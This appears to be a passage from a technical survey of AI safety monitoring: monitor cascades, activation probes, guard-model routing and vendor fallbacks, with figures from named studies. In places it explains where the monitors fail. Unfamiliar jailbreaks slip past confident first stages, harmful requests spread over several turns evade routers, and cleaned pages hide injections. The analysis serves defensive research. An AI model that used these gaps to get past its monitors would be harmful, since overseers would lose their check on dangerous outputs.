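An operator can also help a weak monitor by giving it information from conventional software. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, did this for records of AI agents administering computer systems. These records can be so long that a weak model overlooks an important step or fails to connect two related ones.

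Their system adds three kinds of hints. The first links steps that involve the same file, software package or outside resource, so that the monitor can see how an earlier action led to a later one. The second comes from security scanners, which mark sensitive actions, such as a change to a firewall. For the third, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted and forbidden operations, and a program marks the actions that go beyond it. This gives the monitor some of the context about the task that small detectors usually lack.

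Six inexpensive models then served as monitors. Each first selected suspicious steps, then scored them. The test had 1,037 harmful records that earlier researchers had selected because they were hard to detect, and 620 harmless ones. With the hints, all six models were better at ranking harmful records above harmless ones, by up to 21 percentage points. At a false-positive rate of 5%, recall improved for five of them, by up to 19 points.

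The best recall at that rate was only 51.8%. If one record in 1,000 were harmful, such a monitor would raise about 96 false alarms for each correct alarm. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that these monitors are not good enough to make final decisions about difficult cases, though they could work as an early stage in a cascade.

With the hints, the monitors also overlooked harmful actions completely less often. In most of the remaining failures, the monitor noticed the action but accepted an innocent explanation for it, or described it correctly but scored it too low. Better evidence can't fully correct these errors, so Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest training monitors specifically to assign the right score when they have all the evidence.

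A stronger model helped most in the second stage. In a smaller test with 400 records, GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 18% at a false-positive rate of 5% when it both selected and scored the steps. Recall rose to 31% when a stronger model, Qwen3.6-Flash, selected the steps, and to 46% when Qwen3.6-Flash scored them instead. Using Qwen3.6-Flash for both gave 51%. The second stage reads only the selected steps, so a more expensive model has far fewer tokens to process there.

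## Cascades that send only suspicious cases to a stronger classifier

A monitor that is too weak to make final decisions can still filter requests for a stronger classifier. In this cascade, the operator pays for the stronger classifier on only a small share of requests. But the stronger classifier never receives the harmful requests that the weaker monitor does not flag.

### What a cascade can catch and what it costs

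Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests arrive. A first stage with 95% recall passes on 950 of them, and if the second stage flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 855. Its overall recall is

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

In general, if r₁ is the recall of the first stage and r₂ is the recall of the second stage on the harmful cases it receives,

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

Since r₂ can't be more than 1, overall recall can't exceed r₁. Even with a perfect second stage, this cascade would have only 95% recall.

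Developers who test each stage separately on all the harmful cases don't learn r₂. If the second stage catches 90% of all harmful cases, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 85% to 90%. It is 85% if the two stages miss entirely different cases, and 90% if the second stage would have missed every harmful case the first one dismisses.

False-positive rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests and the second flags 1% of those, the overall rate is 0.1%. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful requests among ten million, such a cascade would raise about 10,000 false alarms instead of 99,999. But the second stage may well flag more than 1% of the harmless requests it receives, because the first stage has already removed those easiest to recognize as harmless.

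For the cost, let c₁ and c₂ be what each stage costs per request, and let e be the escalation rate. Every request goes through the first stage and a share e also goes through the second, so

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.1, or about 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so making it cheaper would save much more than lowering the escalation rate. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the cost would only fall to 33%.

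A cascade can also cost more than running the strong classifier alone. According to *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity, a cascade saves money only if the escalation rate is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is two-thirds in this example.

When harm is rare, the escalation rate nearly equals the first stage's false-positive rate. *StepShield* (2026) makes this point about a cascade for monitoring AI agents, in which fixed rules settled 74.2% of the agents' steps and a language model judged the rest. An operator can therefore work out the cascade's cost from ordinary traffic, but needs a good set of harmful examples to estimate its recall.

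### Reading the input and the output together

Anthropic has published one of the most detailed accounts of a cascade in use. Its Constitutional Classifiers are designed to detect requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. It added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say this made it hard to deploy widely.

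Splitting the work also meant that each classifier saw only the question or only the answer. Some answers look harmless to a reader who doesn't know the question, and the purpose of some requests becomes clear only when the model starts to answer. Leaving out the question is a kind of processing, so it can lower the highest achievable value of recall minus the false-positive rate but never raise it.

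Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches as the acting model writes it, each time together with the prompt. The system saves its work on the prompt and reuses it for each batch. Anthropic used its existing input classifier for this without any special training. Compute rose by 50% over the earlier system because a larger model now read the outputs.

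To compare the systems, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give harmful information despite its safeguards. Anthropic counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single strategy got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Participants found 0.0187 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries with separate classifiers and 0.00885 with the exchange classifier.

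The next version was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third of the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first classifier accounted for about 77% of the system's compute, which matches the formula. The vulnerability rate hardly changed, at 0.00878 per thousand queries, while compute fell by a factor of 5.4. Part of that reduction came from a newer second-stage model, which had already cut compute by a factor of three.

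No participant found a single strategy that got this version to answer all eight questions in enough detail. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the paid program did find such strategies, with substantial effort and automated tools. The published rates therefore describe what the program's participants achieved, not the most a determined expert could do.

### How an activation probe works as a first stage

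The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so the next step was to make it cheaper. An activation probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the acting model has already computed. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's open Gemma models, a simple probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate monitor needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

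The approach goes back to 2025, when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested monitors that need little compute to detect prompts about biological weapons. They monitored prompts partly because the monitor and the acting model could then share the work of processing the same text.

A probe has no separate input, so a cleaning step or length limit elsewhere in the pipeline can't leave it with less than the acting model reads. A guard model needs its own copy of the text, which an operator might shorten to save money. A probe is therefore a natural defense against the most dangerous arrangement described earlier, in which the acting model reads the full page and the monitor reads a cleaned one.

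The probe has to turn thousands of token scores into one decision. Averaging them is the simplest way, but it works badly on long inputs. Suppose a 10,000-token page has a harmful passage of 20 tokens, each scoring 0.9, and all the other tokens score 0.1. The average is 0.1016, almost the same as for a harmless page.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight:

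mₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × mₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the current token's score and mₜ₋₁ is the previous value of the average. The probe's final score is the highest value m reaches. In the example, m rises from 0.1 to 0.875 within five tokens of the start of the harmful passage, however long the rest of the page is.

Taking the highest value can also cause false alarms, since the score could briefly rise at many points in a long harmless page. Kramár and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed cases on long prompts, many with hundreds of thousands of tokens, using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash designed to detect help with cyberattacks. All but the last probe in the table were trained only on shorter inputs.

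| How the probe combines tokens | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A probe that reads the same text as the acting model can therefore still fail if it combines the evidence badly. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

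Training can also make a probe more stable. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd token could not make a whole conversation look harmful. They also gave more weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so the probe doesn't have to score the harmless opening of a conversation as harmful when the conversation turns harmful halfway through. Each change improved the results, and using them together worked best.

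A probe is trained on the activations of one version of the acting model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. An operator would have to retest the probe after each update, and a service that routes requests to several acting models would need a probe for each.

### Anthropic's cascade with a probe

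In the final version of Anthropic's system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% on the probe and 45% on the guard model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the guard model were more independent of each other than those of two guard models, so combining the probe and the guard model worked better than using either alone.

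If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average of 5.5% of the compute needed to run the guard model on everything, compared with 43.3% for the earlier cascade. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, and Cunningham and colleagues report about eightfold. The reduction is about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier.

| System | Compute (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
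|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than for better protection. The vulnerability rates are based on only 13, two, five and one discoveries. If the final system were no better than the one with separate classifiers, its 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the queries as independent, which they probably were not. The conditions also varied, since Anthropic changed the rewards and four of the eight questions partway through, and the systems protected different acting models.

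Anthropic describes the change in refusal rate from the original 0.38% to the new 0.05% as a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the system with separate classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The probe-based system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. These figures come from different periods and acting models, so small differences may not mean much.

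### Using a probe without a second stage

An operator might not need the second stage if the probe is accurate enough. The strongest recent evidence for this is the probe that Alfano and colleagues built to detect cyber misuse. It updates a small running memory with each token, so its score can depend on earlier messages as well as the current one. Its training labels also mark which passages of a conversation are harmful, whereas many earlier probes were trained on a single label for the whole turn or conversation.

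In tests on records of agents at work, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text and scored each passage, caught 72.7%. The researchers set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a separate set. The comparison favors the probe in one respect, because it was trained on about a million labeled passages from the same sources, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions.

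The text monitors did better on single requests when false alarms had to be rare. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless records, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests in an outside test but flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 52.7% and flagged only 0.13%. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless sessions is far too low for blocking users when harm is rare, but it would be reasonable for choosing what a second stage reads.

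Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed the acting model. With 64 users at once, the service produced 4.8% less text when the probe shared a processor with the model, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a processor for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the operator has to pay for the extra processor.

Kramár and colleagues took a middle course and used the second stage only when the probe was unsure. Their cascade has two thresholds. It accepts inputs that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Suppose that 60% of harmful inputs score above the upper threshold, 35% fall in between and 5% are below the lower one. If the language model catches 90% of the cases it receives, overall recall is

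0.60 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 91.5%

This is higher than the 85.5% in the first example but below the 95% that score above the lower threshold. The disadvantage is that nothing corrects the probe when a harmless input scores above the upper threshold.

In one test, a probe that sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone. The error measure gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence for an improvement in accuracy is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash also worked better as a second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an operator should test the candidates before paying for the larger one.

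### How a cascade can beat its stronger stage

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that screening inputs with a probe or other weaker classifier improved on their strongest model alone in some cascades, even though a cascade can't catch anything its first stage doesn't pass on. They attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, so that the first stage removes many more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct ones.

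Suppose the strong classifier catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it catches 96% and flags 3%. If a first stage passes on 98% of harmful cases and 20% of harmless ones, and the two stages' errors are independent, the cascade with the lower threshold catches 94.1% of harmful cases and flags 0.6% of harmless ones. Both rates are better than those of the strong classifier alone at its original threshold.

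The gain disappears if both stages make the same errors. If the first stage forwards every harmless case that the strong classifier would flag, the cascade still flags 3% of harmless cases, and the first stage has only reduced recall. A cascade can also perform worse than one of its components alone if that component is much better at the task. In *CT0*, the cascade scored 8.3 points below its stronger component at judging the results of security tests, and 14.2 points below it at detecting refusals. The fast component was already almost perfect at detecting refusals, so sending cases to the slower one made the results worse.

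Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their result may not hold against adversaries. They tested the monitors on a fixed set of inputs, not against people trying to get past them. A real attacker could look for requests that the weaker stage dismisses.

Even with a fixed set of requests, the first stage can limit how much the cascade catches where protection matters most. In Karne's tests, the monitors that read activations caught less than a quarter of the indirectly worded requests that the acting model answered. A lower first-stage threshold could catch more of them, but the cascade still cannot catch more than its first stage does, however good the second stage is.

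### Learning when to ask the larger model

Many cascades escalate a case when the small first-stage model is uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't show whether a larger model would do better. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate component to predict whether it would.

One experiment used two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3, with one billion and eight billion parameters. On one benchmark, the smaller version had an F1 score of 67.0 and the larger one 70.9. Choosing perfectly between them for each case would have scored 81.5 while using the larger model for only 5.3% of cases. This is higher than the larger model's score because the smaller model was sometimes right when the larger one was wrong.

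To build the training data, the researchers ran both models on labeled examples and marked those where the smaller model was wrong and the larger one was right. They then trained a small neural network to recognize such cases from the smaller model's activations. This network is effectively an activation probe on a guard model instead of the acting model.

Across six benchmarks, SafeRoute sent an average of 19.7% of cases to the larger model and averaged an F1 score of 75.5, compared with 67.2 for the smaller model alone and about 75.0 for the larger one. It also chose which cases to send much more accurately than methods based on the smaller model's uncertainty. It took 25 seconds to process 1,699 prompts, compared with 51 seconds for the larger model and 11 seconds for the smaller one.

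A higher F1 score doesn't necessarily mean the system catches more harm. On the benchmark where the two guard models scored 67.0 and 70.9, SafeRoute raised the share of alarms that were correct from the smaller model's 67.8% to 84.3%, but recall fell slightly, from 66.3% to 64.5%. The larger model's recall was even lower, at 62.1%. An operator who wants to miss fewer harmful cases would need to train the system for that purpose or lower the guard models' thresholds.

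SafeRoute can also send the larger model a case that the smaller one considers harmless. Its recall is therefore not limited by the smaller model's recall, as in an ordinary cascade. It depends on whether SafeRoute recognizes the smaller model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues prove that

SafeRoute's average error ≤ error with perfect choices + M × √(share of wrong choices)

Error here is a standard measure that penalizes confident mistakes, and M depends on how much the two guard models' errors differ. The possible loss scales with the square root of the share of wrong choices, so that share has to fall by three-quarters to halve the possible loss.

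The corrected version of the paper also describes a bug that gave the smaller model different inputs in training and testing. When the software processed prompts and complete exchanges together, it added a placeholder answer to each prompt that lacked one. The guard model then judged the placeholder instead of the user's request. About 70% of the training examples were prompts without answers, so SafeRoute learned from many judgments of the wrong text. Lee and colleagues fixed the bug and repeated all the experiments, and their main conclusions held. Small guard models can be very sensitive to format, yet the bug went unnoticed until someone outside the team reported it.

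### When the first stage is confidently wrong

Escalating uncertain cases works only if the first stage is uncertain when it is wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, a cascade that often failed to escalate wrong decisions because they were made with high confidence. A filter first looks for fixed text patterns. A conventional classifier, which mainly counts words and short phrases, then gives each remaining prompt a score from 0 to 1. If the score is between 0.35 and 0.65, a small neural network called Mamba-130M decides.

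The classifier had an F1 score of 0.968 on new prompts from the same sources as its training data. The full cascade scored only 0.911, probably because the pattern filter made final decisions on about 18% of prompts before they reached the better stages. Fewer than 2% of prompts reached Mamba-130M, so it could do little to improve the score.

Majhi and colleagues then tested the cascade on five collections of jailbreak prompts that were not used to train the classifier. The first two stages passed 2,307 of the 3,196 malicious prompts (72.2%) as harmless. The researchers explain that the classifier gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data, so it can classify an unfamiliar attack as harmless with high confidence. They say all 2,307 prompts were classified too confidently to be escalated, but they also report that escalation caught 397 of them. That leaves 1,910 missed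 attacks, about 60% of the total, which is consistent with the cascade's published F1 score of 0.573.

Mamba-130M alone had an F1 score of 0.981 on the same test. Malicious prompts made up 97% of the test, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored slightly higher, at 0.985. The published precision and recall imply that Mamba-130M flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. Sending all the traffic to Mamba-130M would have caught far more attacks, but might have produced too many false alarms.

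Widening the range of scores that trigger escalation raised the cascade's F1 score from 0.478, with a range of 0.45 to 0.55, to 0.573. The same change made almost no difference on familiar prompts, so an operator who chose the range using only those prompts would have seen no reason to escalate more inputs.

### Cascades on altered inputs

Altering the inputs can also make a first stage confidently wrong. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) studied this with image classifiers. A small network labeled each picture and passed it to a larger one if its confidence was below 70%. On unaltered pictures in ten categories, the cascade was 92.2% accurate, close to the larger network's 94.1%, and used about 60% as much energy.

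The researchers then added noise, blur and other defects, and the cascade failed in three ways:

- With ten categories and mild noise, the larger network was still 84% accurate, compared with 67% for the small one. But the small network's confidence had become a poor guide to which pictures it should pass on, and the cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that better choices could have recovered.
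- With 100 categories and severe noise, both networks fell below 10%, so passing on more pictures would not have helped.
- When defects built up gradually over a series of pictures, the small network passed on fewer of them. With ten categories, the escalation rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%.

Gradual damage would be the hardest of these problems for an operator to notice. The cascade's answers changed less often from one picture to the next, and its costs would have fallen along with the escalation rate. Both changes could look like improvements, but the study shows that a lower escalation rate is not always one. The study used small image networks and did not test text or safety monitors, so it can't show how often cleaned or summarized text has this effect.

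A rough calculation shows how many injections a text cascade could miss. Suppose the acting model reads full web pages, and cleaning hides 40% of injections from any stage that reads the cleaned version. The first stage sends the second 95% of the injections it can see and 10% of pages that look harmless. The second stage flags 90% of the injections it can see and 1% of pages that look harmless. The errors are independent.

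| First stage reads | Second stage reads | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full page | Full page | 85.5% |
| Full page | Cleaned page | 51.7% |
| Cleaned page | Full page | 54.9% |
| Cleaned page | Cleaned page | 51.3% |

Giving the full page to only one stage recovers almost none of the missed injections. If only the second stage gets it, most hidden injections never reach that stage. The first stage can flag them when it has the full page, but a second stage that doesn't see the evidence clears nearly all of them. A probe on the acting model reads the full page automatically, but the operator still has to send that page to the second stage.

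## Routers that decide which model answers

A cascade decides which monitors read a request, while a router decides which acting model answers it. Cost routers and safety fallbacks can both send a harmful request to a weaker model, with different risks. A cost router does this when the request looks easy, and the weaker model may have had less safety training. A safety fallback does it after a monitor has flagged the request, because a less capable model can't give as dangerous an answer.

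### When a weaker model is safer

A weaker model may answer more harmful requests, but each answer may do less damage. For a harmful request,

expected harm = chance of an answer × damage the answer does

Suppose a strong model answers 1% of harmful requests and a weak one answers 20%. If an answer from the strong model does 10 times as much damage as one from the weak model, sending these requests to the weak model doubles the expected harm. If it does 50 times as much damage, the same routing cuts the expected harm by 60%.

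The difference in damage between models depends on the topic. Almost any language model can write a threatening letter, so the safer model is the one that refuses more often. Planning a complex cyberattack takes much more ability, so a weaker model may be safer even if it refuses less. The fallbacks that OpenAI and Anthropic use mainly cover topics where ability matters, such as cybersecurity and biology.

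| | Cost router | Safety fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing the weaker model | The request looks easy | A monitor flagged the request |
| Main danger | The weaker model answers a harmful request that the stronger one would refuse | The monitor misses a harmful request and the stronger model answers it |
| Effect of a mistake on a harmless request | A worse answer | A worse answer |

### How a cost router decides

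*RouteLLM* describes a router that learns from people's preferences between answers. *RouteLLM* (2024) starts with a component that estimates the probability that a strong model's answer to a query q will beat a weak model's. The router compares this estimate with a threshold α:

- if P(strong model wins | q) < α, the weak model answers
- otherwise, the strong model answers

With α at 0.6, a coding question with an estimate of 0.8 goes to the strong model, and a question about cancellation terms with an estimate of 0.3 goes to the weak one. Raising α saves money because the weak model then answers more questions.

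*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that this router directly predicts which answer a person would prefer. The router doesn't estimate how hard or dangerous a query is. The same survey reports that such routers can work with new pairs of models without retraining, though less well if the quality gap between the new models follows a different pattern. An operator could therefore switch to a cheaper weak model with poor safety training, and the router would keep sending it the same requests.

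Routers also tend to process very little text. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), existing single-turn routers treat each query in isolation. If a user spreads a harmful request over several messages, such a router may classify each message as an easy question.

### Where cost routers send harmful requests

The DSC ("diverse, simple, and categorized") benchmark tests how routers handle different kinds of queries, including harmful ones. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, collected 3,087 queries, many of them simple enough for a weak model to answer as well as a strong one. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, an existing safety test, to represent jailbreak attempts.

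The tests covered three open routers from the RouteLLM project and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. One RouteLLM router uses matrix factorization, a technique common in recommendation systems. Another uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the third uses Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. One Bedrock router chooses between two sizes of Llama 3, and the other chooses between Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the share of queries each router sent to the stronger model.

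| Router | Easy coding problems | Simple arithmetic | Writing tasks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 99.8% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| BERT | 100% | 98% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 24% | 70% | 75% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 7% | 64% | 70% | 10% |
| Random choice | 51% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

The BERT router sent nearly every easy coding and arithmetic problem to the expensive model, which wasted money, and sent 92% of the harmful requests to the weaker one. The matrix factorization router did much the same. (A single run of 50 requests can't produce 69.3%, so the figure for Bedrock's Llama router probably comes from repeated runs.)

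To see how this affected safety, Kassem and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Mistral 7B, an early open model. Mistral answered all the harmful requests. GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones but answered 60% when the testers used their most effective jailbreak. At these rates, a service using the matrix factorization router would answer 96% of the plainly worded requests, and one using the BERT router would answer 92%, compared with about 50% if the service chose a model at random.

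This is an extreme case, because few operators would now choose a weak model that never refuses. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test used only 50 requests. The Bedrock figures also don't show how much harm resulted, since Claude 3 Haiku has its own safety training. But the routers' choices would be just as unhelpful with newer models if the cheaper one refused less often.

### Why quality preferences can misroute harmful requests

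The open routers learned from about 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and another 120,000 synthetic examples judged by GPT-4. These comparisons record which answer was better, not which was safer. If both models refuse a harmful request, the result may be a tie, which trains a router to treat the cheaper, weak model as good enough. If only the strong model refuses, the person who asked may prefer the weak model's answer, which also trains the router to favor the weak model.

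Kassem and colleagues offer some evidence that the training data is responsible. Of 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the data. But they also write that the examples most similar to AdvBench mostly favor the strong model, which should have steered harmful requests to the strong model instead. Sorting the training data by topic could settle the question, but they considered this too expensive.

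There is better evidence that the routers respond to a query's topic instead of its difficulty. Adding words typical of math or programming to other queries changed an average of 98% of the routing decisions. Moving the threshold also affected whole topics at once. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of math questions sent to the strong model from 100% to zero.

Lowering the threshold probably won't solve the problem. The matrix factorization router sent even fewer harmful requests than writing tasks to the strong model, so a threshold low enough to send it the harmful requests would probably also send it most of the writing tasks, and much of the saving would disappear. It would be more practical to test how the weak model handles harmful requests before connecting it to a router.

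### Comparing a safety router with a single model

Some routers choose the model they predict is least likely to give a harmful answer. An operator could instead use the safest single model for everything, so researchers usually compare the router with that model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers choose that single model. One major routing benchmark chooses the best model using results on the test data, which no operator would have in advance.

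Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 requests in seven categories from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests. They compared the model that did best on the test requests with the one that did best on the training requests. The difference in the share of requests that received a harmful answer shows how much better a single model looks when it is chosen with hindsight.

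The difference was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when requests were split at random, and 4.5 to 11.3 points when whole categories were kept out of training. A random split puts similar requests in the training and test sets, so the same model tends to do well on both. The safest model in familiar categories may do much worse in a new one.

The table shows average harm in one experiment that held out whole categories. The gap for two models is slightly smaller here than the 4.5 points above, which come from another run.

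| Models available | Single model chosen on the test data | Single model chosen on the training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With all 44 models available, the hindsight choice caused no harm, because in every group of test requests at least one model happened to give no harmful answers. No model did so across all 393 requests. Even a perfect router could therefore only tie with the hindsight choice. At every size, the router did better on average than the model chosen on the training data.

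Little of that improvement came from matching models to individual requests. In 91% of the tests with two models, the router sent every request to the one model an operator would have chosen from the training data. Using the router's average predictions to pick one model for all requests accounted for 98% of its gain with two models and all of it with more. But when the requests were split at random, the router used several models much more often and beat even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average.

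The size of the effect varies widely. Only three of seven sets of safety tests met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. Copyright requests account for much of the result on HELM, and removing them in one check reduced the difference between the two ways of splitting the data from 4.1 to 1.1 points. The 11.3-point figure comes from counting an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges did. It would be 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone. Hindsight also carried no penalty in the routing benchmark's own setting, with all 20 of its models available.

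An operator who chooses a model by its harm score alone could also end up with a service that refuses too many harmless requests. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm score refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the typical model.

### When the injection arrives after the choice

A router can take an injection into account only if it reads the page before choosing a model. In the earlier hotel example, the pipeline fetched the page first. If an agent instead fetches the page during the task, the router chooses a model based only on the traveler's request, before the injection arrives.

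Bhatti and Vaddina estimated how much such an early choice could help on AgentDojo, which Liu also used. Their estimate assumed a perfect router that always picked the safest model for each scenario. In one set of 949 scenarios with five model setups, the single setup chosen on the training data caused harm in 2.3% of cases. The perfect router would have reduced this to 0.5%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. Across all the sets they examined, the gain was at most two points.

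A real router would gain less, because it can't know what the tool results will contain. But the gain is small partly because the best models were already so safe on this test. In another set, one setup caused harm in only 0.2% of scenarios, so a router could prevent very little. Bhatti and Vaddina caution that AgentDojo can't show what routing would achieve with several models that each resist different attacks. The estimate also doesn't cover a router that switches models during a task.

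Defenses changed harm much more than this. GPT-4o caused harm in 47.7% of AgentDojo runs without a defense and in 6.8% with the strongest defense. This suggests that an operator could reduce harm more by checking tool results after routing than by choosing a better model beforehand, unless the chosen model is already very safe.

A cost router may also choose a model before anyone knows whether the hotel's page contains an injection. A question about cancellation terms looks easy, so the router may send it to a small model. In the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, small models followed plain-text injections more often than larger ones did.

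### OpenAI's fallback for cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with a monitor for risky cybersecurity requests. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out cybersecurity content, and a reasoning model then decides which kind of risk it presents, if any. OpenAI used the results to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models, investigate threats and take action against accounts.

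On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model flagged 77.8% of the users' prompts and 88.8% of the acting model's responses that it should have flagged. Only 37.1% of its flags on prompts and 24.1% of its flags on responses were correct. OpenAI accepted many false alarms to catch more dangerous requests, so ordinary programmers could also lose access to the model they had chosen.

Some users apparently weren't told when their requests were rerouted. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user on the forum Hacker News reported slower and different responses on February 12, and said they then found GPT-5.2 in the program's logs. This is one person's account, but on February 16, Matin (2026), in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, added a notice to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The notice appears whenever the model that answers differs from the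 one the user requested. It explains the switch to GPT-5.2 and tells users how to apply for trusted access, which OpenAI offers to people who do legitimate security work.

For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead runs an additional check while the user waits, then continues or withholds the answer. It may also let the user retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that doesn't use this check but is still subject to OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI promises not to use this control to switch models silently.

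The system is different again for developers who use OpenAI's specialized cybersecurity models through its API, the interface that connects software to the models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary loss of access but doesn't mention a fallback model. An error leaves a task unfinished, but the developer knows that the intended model didn't answer.

### Anthropic's fallbacks

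Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and argued that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal.

At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic chose this so that it could release the model for other uses while it improved the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) describes an update in which the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but still passed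 questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier catches as many harmful requests as the old one. Suppose there were 10,000 biology fallbacks before the update and ten of them were harmful. The total would fall to about 1,500 whether the new version caught all ten or none. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement doesn't include a recall figure.

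The fallback model now depends on the topic as well as the model the user chose, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Flagged cybersecurity requests go to | Flagged biology requests go to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Opus 5 can receive biology requests because Anthropic considers it much less able than Fable 5 to carry out the long research projects that worry the company most. It is not the fallback for cybersecurity requests, and it has its own fallback for them. The receiving model also has its own safeguards and may block the request again. Mistral 7B did not provide this protection in the DSC tests.

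Anthropic's classifiers also check more text than most cost routers do. They cover everything the model reads, including web results, files and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. In the hotel example, a page with a passage about hacking could move the whole conversation to another model, even if the traveler's request was harmless.

### Which model did the evaluators test?

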